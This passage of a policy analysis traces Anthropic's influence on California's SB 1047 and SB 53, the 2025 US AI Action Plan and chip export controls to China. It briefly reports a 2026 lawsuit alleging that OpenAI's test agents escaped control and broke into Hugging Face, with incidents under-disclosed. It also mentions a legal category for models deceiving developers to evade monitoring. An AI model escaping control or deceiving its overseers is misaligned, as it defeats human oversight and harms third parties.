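State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later law, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and cybersecurity safeguards before training such a model, and to make sure they could shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable serious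 harm. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire an outside auditor.

A developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million.

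On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. Its main objection was to *pre-harm enforcement*, the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things.

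Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would publish a safety plan and choose what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies for failing to publish a plan, failing to follow it, or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened and a weakness in the plan had contributed, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

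One gap in the proposal is that a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and beyond that point greater harm doesn't increase the threat of liability.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, a supporter of the bill, lists the changes. They removed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers had to take "reasonable care", and the quality of their safety plans would help determine whether they had. Some changes made the bill stricter, such as requiring developers to publish their plans and audit reports and allowing the state to write binding rules for auditors.

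Wiener said the amendments dealt with the industry's core concerns but did not give everyone everything, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. It still worried about the state's role in audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

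OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to manage, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to making state bodies responsible for enforcing safety plans. But most of its arguments would have applied to any state law on frontier models.

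Other opponents' objections were harder to resolve with amendments. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August changes had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems with its basic design. The state Senate nevertheless gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9.

Newsom vetoed it in September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argues that rules for only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned a report from experts.

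### From the veto to SB 53

Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason to make AI developers disclose their own risk assessments. The report endorsed no particular bill, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

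Wiener used it as the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must:

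- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
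- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its own compliance
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who report serious dangers or violations.

Developers with less revenue have lighter duties. Only the Attorney General can sue over the framework, reports and statements, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no fine under it.

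### How much Anthropic's advice mattered

The table compares Anthropic's main requests of July 2024 with the amended SB 1047 and with SB 53.

| Anthropic's request | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI regulator | Partly: an existing agency took over, under a board | Yes |
| Companies choose the content of their safety plans | Partly: "reasonable care" and compulsory audits | Yes, if the plan addresses ten topics |
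| 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | Yes, except in emergencies |
| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly | Yes |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| Liability for a catastrophe depends partly on the quality of the plan | Yes | No |

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's letter much more than it resembles SB 1047, but that doesn't prove the letter caused the changes. Many companies wanted a lighter bill, and after the veto Wiener needed one that Newsom would sign.

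The clearest evidence of influence is from August 2024, when Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and made the quality of a safety plan count towards "reasonable care". The second change is especially strong evidence because it was an unusual idea that Anthropic had proposed only three weeks earlier. But Newsom vetoed that bill. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms, although Anthropic had called liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Anthropic had also warned that transparency alone might leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 added only small fines to that incentive.

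The bill's opponents won at least as much. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still required independent audits from 2030 and carried a maximum penalty of $10 million. Later amendments dropped the audits, cut the penalty to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic backed the amended bill, but several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still refused to support it.

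Anthropic's endorsement may have mattered more as a political signal than as technical advice. Anthropic's letter assured legislators that a frontier developer could operate under the rules, and the committee used it as the argument in favour in its analysis. This would have made it harder for trade associations to present SB 53 as unworkable. The endorsement's effect on the vote count is unknown, and the Senate had already passed the bill once, by 37 votes to 0.

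The report also had less influence on the law's scope than its prominence suggests. The experts warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. Newsom had raised a similar objection to SB 1047. Yet SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The trade associations pointed out the inconsistency, while Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies.

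### How much was already standard practice

SB 53 required much of what the leading developers were already doing. The law includes a finding that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic told legislators that the requirements would formalise what it and many others did, and Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

Critics can fairly ask what a company gives up by supporting a law it already obeys. Anthropic answered that voluntary practices might not last, because competition could give developers more and more reason to cut back on safety and disclosure. The late and missing safety reports of 2025 support this answer. A law also applies to companies that never made voluntary promises, which reduces the free-rider problem for those that kept theirs.

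Some of SB 53's duties were new. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and no federal law protected safety staff in quite this way. A developer also now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. But it can still weaken the framework, because the law sets no minimum safety standard and requires only that the company publish the new version and explain the change.

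### What a $1 million penalty can do

The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, and even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, it is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Whether the penalty works depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a safety report costs a developer $300,000 to prepare, and the state has a 50% chance of noticing if it is never published. The expected penalty for not publishing is then up to $500,000, so publishing can be cheaper even for a company that doesn't care about its reputation.

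The penalty is a weaker deterrent for the developer in the earlier example, which would save $12 million a year by dropping its promised outside tests once no new law was in prospect. If its framework contains that promise, SB 53 makes breaking it illegal. But a single $1 million penalty would not outweigh the saving, even if detection were certain. Offsetting it would take at least 12 separate violations, or at least 24 if the state had only an even chance of catching each one, and the law does not explain how to count violations. A lawsuit could also damage the company's reputation more than the fine would, and a scandal could lead to a stricter law. Overall, SB 53 gives developers a strong reason to publish but a much weaker one to delay a valuable model.

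SB 1047 carried larger penalties, but after the August amendments, a developer would have faced them for skipping a test only if doing so caused harm or an imminent risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in New York it helped opponents of the RAISE Act argue for a weaker law.

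### Enforcement and the suit against OpenAI

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The accusation would have had no legal consequences under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 it is an alleged violation of the law. OpenAI says the requirement did not apply to that model. A court could settle that dispute, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so neither the Midas Project nor a rival developer can bring the case.

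The public can see little of how the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

The state's most important action against a frontier developer so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites a Civil Code provision on public nuisances and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A *public nuisance* interferes with rights that a community or many people share. The title page does not mention SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a part in the case because "unlawful" practices can include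 breaches of other statutes.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

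OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His answer on transparency is hard to reconcile with the gap between 80 incidents and 27, unless OpenAI can show that the rest were trivial or that the two figures count different things.

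SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Amendments in 2025 had limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. As a result, OpenAI may not have had to report many of the times it lost control.

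The older laws also offer stronger remedies, although the Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation. The state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53. But Bonta is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. Such orders could affect a developer's conduct far more than the fine. In 2024 Anthropic called the Attorney General's power to seek them before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach". Bonta is seeking them after an attack, partly to prevent another.

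### The attempt to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

In its 2024 letter, OpenAI made the main arguments for a single federal standard: national security is a federal responsibility, expertise is scarce, and a patchwork of state laws could slow American companies down. Anthropic partly agrees. It told California's legislators that the federal government would ideally handle frontier safety, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The two companies therefore disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. If Congress overrode state laws without setting its own standard, it would remove the patchwork but leave no binding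 safety rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium would have made SB 53 unenforceable before Newsom could sign it. California Attorney General Bonta argued in letters to congressional leaders that states needed to be able to respond because AI was changing so quickly, according to a statement from his office. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly opposed the moratorium. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Given that margin, the Senate would almost certainly have done so without Anthropic's opposition.

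President Trump tried another approach in an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

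The order put pressure on the states but left it to Congress to override their laws. SB 53 was still in force eight months later, when *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions* (Dastin, 2026) described its requirements. If Congress did override SB 53, Anthropic could not keep it in force, whatever the company had contributed to the text.

Preemption might not protect OpenAI from a suit like Bonta's. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to all businesses, so a federal law that displaced only AI-specific rules would leave both in place. To block such suits, Congress would have to exempt AI companies from laws that other companies must obey, which would be much harder to defend.

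### From advice to campaigning

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who is elected to Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single, light federal standard, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

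Hall and Deardorff argue that a lobbyist's help is useful mainly to legislators who already agree, so a company with few allies in Congress gains little by briefing its opponents. Campaign spending, unlike advice, can help replace those opponents. But it also makes the company's technical advice easier to dismiss, because officials it tried to defeat have reason to doubt that its warnings are disinterested.

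Anthropic then turned to the next presidential election. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, reported in October that the company was hiring someone to build a team to teach candidates and their advisers about AI policy. According to the job description, the work would involve treating both parties equally and planning for party platforms, conventions and the transition to a new administration. This could let Anthropic reach a future president before the government settles its policy, when advice is most likely to change it.

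Bruce Freed, who heads the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had not seen such a formal programme before. He saw it as an effort "aimed at shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Anthropic's record fits "shaping" better than "staving off", since it endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. In the job description, the company says it wants candidates to understand "the case for governing it well".

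Freed's concern is still reasonable, because the team will also run Anthropic's political funding. A candidate may find it hard to treat a briefing as neutral education when the people giving it control campaign money, even if both parties get equal access.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, a little over a year after he and his colleagues published the report behind SB 53. Since January he had served on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body meant to hold Anthropic to its public-benefit mission. He left the trust to take the job.

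When an expert helps design regulation for an industry and then takes a senior job in it, the public has reason to question the original advice. Even without an improper agreement, experts who know that frontier developers may one day employ them could lean towards rules that developers find tolerable, perhaps without noticing. Birhane and colleagues list the movement of former policymakers into AI companies as one of the patterns of corporate capture. In this case, the law that followed the report closely matched what his future employer had requested.

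Cuéllar's move from the trust raises a separate problem. Trustees are supposed to judge the company's executives from outside, and he became an executive after seven months. Future trustees might be less willing to challenge management if they thought the company could later hire them.

The timing is a partial reply, since Cuéllar completed the report seven months before he joined the trust. He was also only one of the group's three leaders. Nor was the report especially favourable to Anthropic. It emphasised independent evaluation, which legislators weakened by removing the audits, and it cautioned against the kind of size threshold that Anthropic later praised. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 repeatedly cited the report to support their objections, so they are unlikely to have considered it Anthropic's work.

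Anthropic described Cuéllar to Reuters as a consensus builder with wide experience of government. Oren Cass, a friend of his who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be open-minded towards the Trump administration. These are good reasons for a company to hire him, but they don't address the objection. Barring people from joining a frontier developer for a year or two after they advise a government on regulating it would address it better, though it would make it somewhat harder to find experts willing to serve.

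California is also Anthropic's customer. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, June 29, 2026) reported a partnership under which the state buys Anthropic's products at a discount. The state therefore has a financial interest in good relations with a company it regulates, and a discount can strengthen that interest by making it more expensive to switch suppliers. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out may sound more plausible because its main rival supplies the state.

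The state has a good answer to part of this criticism. Governments often buy from companies they regulate, and a discount saves taxpayers money. Newsom, who made the deal, does not control enforcement, because Californians elect the Attorney General separately. Bonta's case against OpenAI concerns an attack that OpenAI has acknowledged, so he has a reason to bring it other than favouritism towards Anthropic. Bonta would face a harder test if Anthropic broke its own framework and he had to decide whether to sue a company that the governor had chosen as a partner.

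## The 2025 US AI Action Plan and the sale of advanced chips to China

Anthropic and California's legislators agreed that government should address catastrophic risks from AI, but in Washington the company was advising an administration whose priority was speed. In his first week in office, President Trump ordered a plan for American dominance in AI, and in February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in it. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported more than 8,000 submissions. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23.

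### Requests and results

Anthropic (2025) sent its advice on March 6. OpenAI followed a week later with a submission signed by its global affairs chief, Lehane (2025). Both companies presented their requests as ways to stay ahead of China. The table compares these requests with the text of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | Anthropic's request | Action Plan | Result | OpenAI's request |
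|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Keep the US AI Safety Institute, develop national-security tests with developers, and provide classified computing | CAISI evaluates frontier models with developers; agencies recruit leading researchers and use more classified computing | Adopted | Voluntary testing through a single federal "front door", with protection from state laws in return |
| Security of laboratories | Share threat intelligence, speed up security clearances, and write security standards for AI computing clusters | Agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders; new standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use | Adopted in part | Classified threat intelligence and faster clearances |
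| Chip export controls | Restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, tighten the worldwide chip rule, and fund enforcement | Location checks on chips, more monitoring abroad, and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment; no mention of the H20 | Adopted in part | Loosen the worldwide rule for friendly countries and keep strict controls on China |
| Energy supply | Build 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, speed up permits, and use federal land | Faster permits, federal land and a better grid, but no numerical target | Adopted, except for the target | Faster permits and a national programme to build power lines |
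| Transparency rules | Encourage companies to disclose how they test and secure their models | Nothing | Absent | No disclosure rules; relief from state laws on frontier models |

Anthropic probably asked for less than it wanted. It asked the White House only to "encourage" disclosure, although seven months earlier it had warned California that transparency alone might be too weak an incentive. It also wrote that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security, but for the time being it asked only that the government become able to gather that evidence. Modest requests are easier to grant, so the share of requests that succeeded overstates Anthropic's influence on the government.

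OpenAI did not get everything it asked for either. It wanted companies that cooperated with federal testers to be exempt from state rules on frontier models. The plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws hardened that position. OpenAI also devoted a section of its proposals to copyright, which the plan does not mention.

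### Why the matches prove little

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. As with SB 53, the overlap alone doesn't prove influence.

Energy is the clearest example, because Trump would almost certainly have promised faster permits without Anthropic's advice. He had set up a National Energy Dominance Council in February 2025, before Anthropic sent its submission, and the submission praised him for making energy supply a "Day 1 priority". Anthropic added only the 50-gigawatt target, which the plan left out.

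Many others asked for similar things. Just Security summarised submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, several think tanks and business groups. There were thousands of responses, so almost any sensible recommendation would match at least one of them. The plan's wording on testing is closer to OpenAI's submission than to Anthropic's. OpenAI had suggested checking foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", and the plan gives CAISI that job in nearly the same words.

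The plan also supports research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and into ways of controlling AI systems. Anthropic commended this support, though neither area appears among the recommendations in its submission. Anthropic seems to have overstated one match between the plan and its submission. It said the plan would have the White House budget office address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. That phrase comes from Anthropic's own submission, and the plan gives the budget office smaller jobs, such as helping to create a procurement "toolbox".

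The survival of the US AI Safety Institute is the most likely example of AI developers influencing the plan. The administration could have closed the institute along with Biden's other AI measures, but the plan gave it, by then called CAISI, more than a dozen tasks. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve it, and OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it. Meyer (2025) found that the leading companies had very different ideas about regulation, so their agreement on this point may have helped persuade officials. But the administration also had its own uses for the institute, such as testing Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. The tasks came without new money, which only Congress could provide.

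The companies had access to the administration, which Lehane called "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. The dispute over chips is a better test of influence because the government could not satisfy every company that had access.

### Chip export controls and the H20

Under US *export controls*, a company needs a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A company that knowingly sells without a licence commits a crime. The controls cover chips made in Taiwan because American technology goes into making them. Since October 2022 the bureau has restricted sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels.

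Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, responded by making slower versions for China, including the H20, introduced in 2024. The H20 can do only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, so it is poorly suited to training a model from scratch. But its *memory bandwidth*, how fast it can read stored data, is higher than the H100's.

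Bandwidth matters because a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a single stream of text, the upper limit is roughly

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model**

An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second with a model that takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can produce at most about 48 tokens per second with the same model. Serving many users at once makes calculation speed more important, but the H20 is still a strong chip for running models.

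Running models had also become part of training them. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and rewards the successful attempts, so the model has to generate a lot of text. Anthropic therefore called the H20's exemption from the controls a loophole and asked the administration to close it. OpenAI similarly suggested that controls on China could expand to cover chips needed for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning.

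Anthropic argued mainly that computing power largely determines how capable a model can be, so a shortage of chips would slow China's progress towards AI with military uses. The company also had a commercial interest in tighter controls, because Chinese developers compete with it and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to American buyers.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia and its allies think the controls help China in the long run. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs with Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. If Washington bans the sales, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and write software for its chips. Huawei then gains a protected market, money for research and eventually a product to sell to the rest of the world, while Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its next generation of chips. Commerce Secretary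 Lutnick adopted this argument in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Anthropic replied that the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sold. It also cited testimony from Lutnick himself and from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, that Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips.

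Which company has the better argument depends partly on the period considered. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H20 adds to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Anthropic has the better argument over a year or two. Over ten years, Nvidia's argument is stronger because Huawei's investment depends on how many customers it expects. But Nvidia's argument holds only if the Chinese government lets companies become dependent on American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

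The two companies also argued in public. When Anthropic described methods of smuggling chips into China in spring 2025, an Nvidia spokesman dismissed the examples as "tall tales".

### From the worldwide rule to the H200

In its last days, the Biden administration had issued the *AI diffusion rule*, which divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move more countries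 into the top one and remove caps on computing power there.

Neither company got what it wanted. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and had offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time, as it did in the Middle East that month. *America's AI Action Plan* called for export deals that meet American security requirements. *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary for exporters, predicted that these requirements would resemble the terms of the Middle East deals. Anthropic could count the requirements as a small part of what it had asked for.

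Anthropic at first got the restriction it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025, about five weeks after Anthropic's submission, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which halted the sales. Members of Congress from both parties had asked for the same restriction after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's submission influenced the decision.

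The success lasted three months. The administration then quietly assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. This was about a week before the release of the Action Plan, which describes denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. Anthropic quoted that passage to the administration and asked it to keep export controls on the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD instead agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

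In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same calculation speed, which is more than six times the H20's. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had asked the government for controls on even the weakened H20.

### Congress and the position in late 2026

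Some legislators tried to restrict the sales by law. In the autumn of 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

The attempts continued in 2026. In June, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, backed a bipartisan bill to protect the chip controls (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's new defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach that act and two other chip bills to the final defence package. *US Congress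 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

The act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department could still approve sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, case by case. Passing the act would therefore not restore the restriction Anthropic requested in March 2025. The political debate used to be about whether China may buy the H20 and is now about far more powerful chips.

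Enforcement has also been a problem. In June 2026, officials feared that Chinese companies had already obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and issued guidance to close the loophole, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had asked for more funding for the export-control bureau, but the Action Plan proposed only more monitoring.

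For months, few H200s reached China under licence. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. If the government's 25 percent share applied to all of these sales, it would come to $600 million.

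Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and its forecast included no further licensed sales. The US government had not withdrawn its approval, so the pause does not show that Anthropic's advice succeeded. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

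### Explanations for the difference

Anthropic's advice was most successful where the government had to give up little to follow it. Faster permits, more federal use of AI and voluntary testing all suited an administration that wanted to move quickly and beat China. Advice that required money, such as the request to fund export enforcement, was less successful. The advice on the H20 conflicted with Nvidia's revenue and with trade talks, and from August 2025 with the government's own income from the sales. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly help officials do what they already want to do.

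But commercial conflict can't explain every failure. Encouraging companies to disclose their safety tests would have had almost no commercial cost, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety frameworks. The plan left disclosure out, probably because it sounded like regulation the administration had promised to remove. Two months later, Anthropic got a transparency law in California, where legislators already wanted one.

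Nvidia's better access to Trump is one explanation for the decisions on chips, but access did not always protect the company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House in January 2025, and the government stopped H20 sales less than three months later. Huang also met Trump shortly before the H20 reversal, and *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes him as often at the president's side.

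Diplomacy fits the timing of these decisions better. The April 2025 halt came as the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other, and the July reversal came during a truce. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea. When the two leaders met again in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) covered the chip dispute alongside the meeting. If officials were using chips as a bargaining tool, better technical advice about memory bandwidth would have made little difference.

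Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may also have hurt its case. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was isolated in most AI policy fights and was the only frontier lab that had refused to sign a letter, led by Huang, against restrictions on open-weight models. But much of this isolation came after the decisions on the H20 and H200. Republicans in Congress who opposed the sales were on better terms with the White House, and they could not stop the sales either.

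Officials may also have rejected the advice on its merits because they found Nvidia's argument more convincing. Many people who want the United States to lead in AI believe it should do so by selling American chips abroad.

Huang's departure is a limited test of how much his personal access mattered. He resigned on November 12, 2026, after news reports about his private life, one of which had raised national-security concerns. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) described him as the AI industry's biggest champion. Bessent defended the existing policy on older chips about a week after he resigned, so the administration's position evidently did not depend on Huang alone. Scott's support for the Blackwell ban followed within three weeks and may be partly due to the scandal, but the AI Overwatch Act had been in the Senate's defence bill since July.

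## Anthropic and the Pentagon: safety limits written into a contract

The Trump administration could reject Anthropic's advice on chips without losing anything it needed from the company. The Pentagon had more to lose because it relied on Anthropic's model, Claude, for classified work. Anthropic also had a contract with the Pentagon, and a contract is the only instrument that a developer can enforce itself.

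### What terms of use can do

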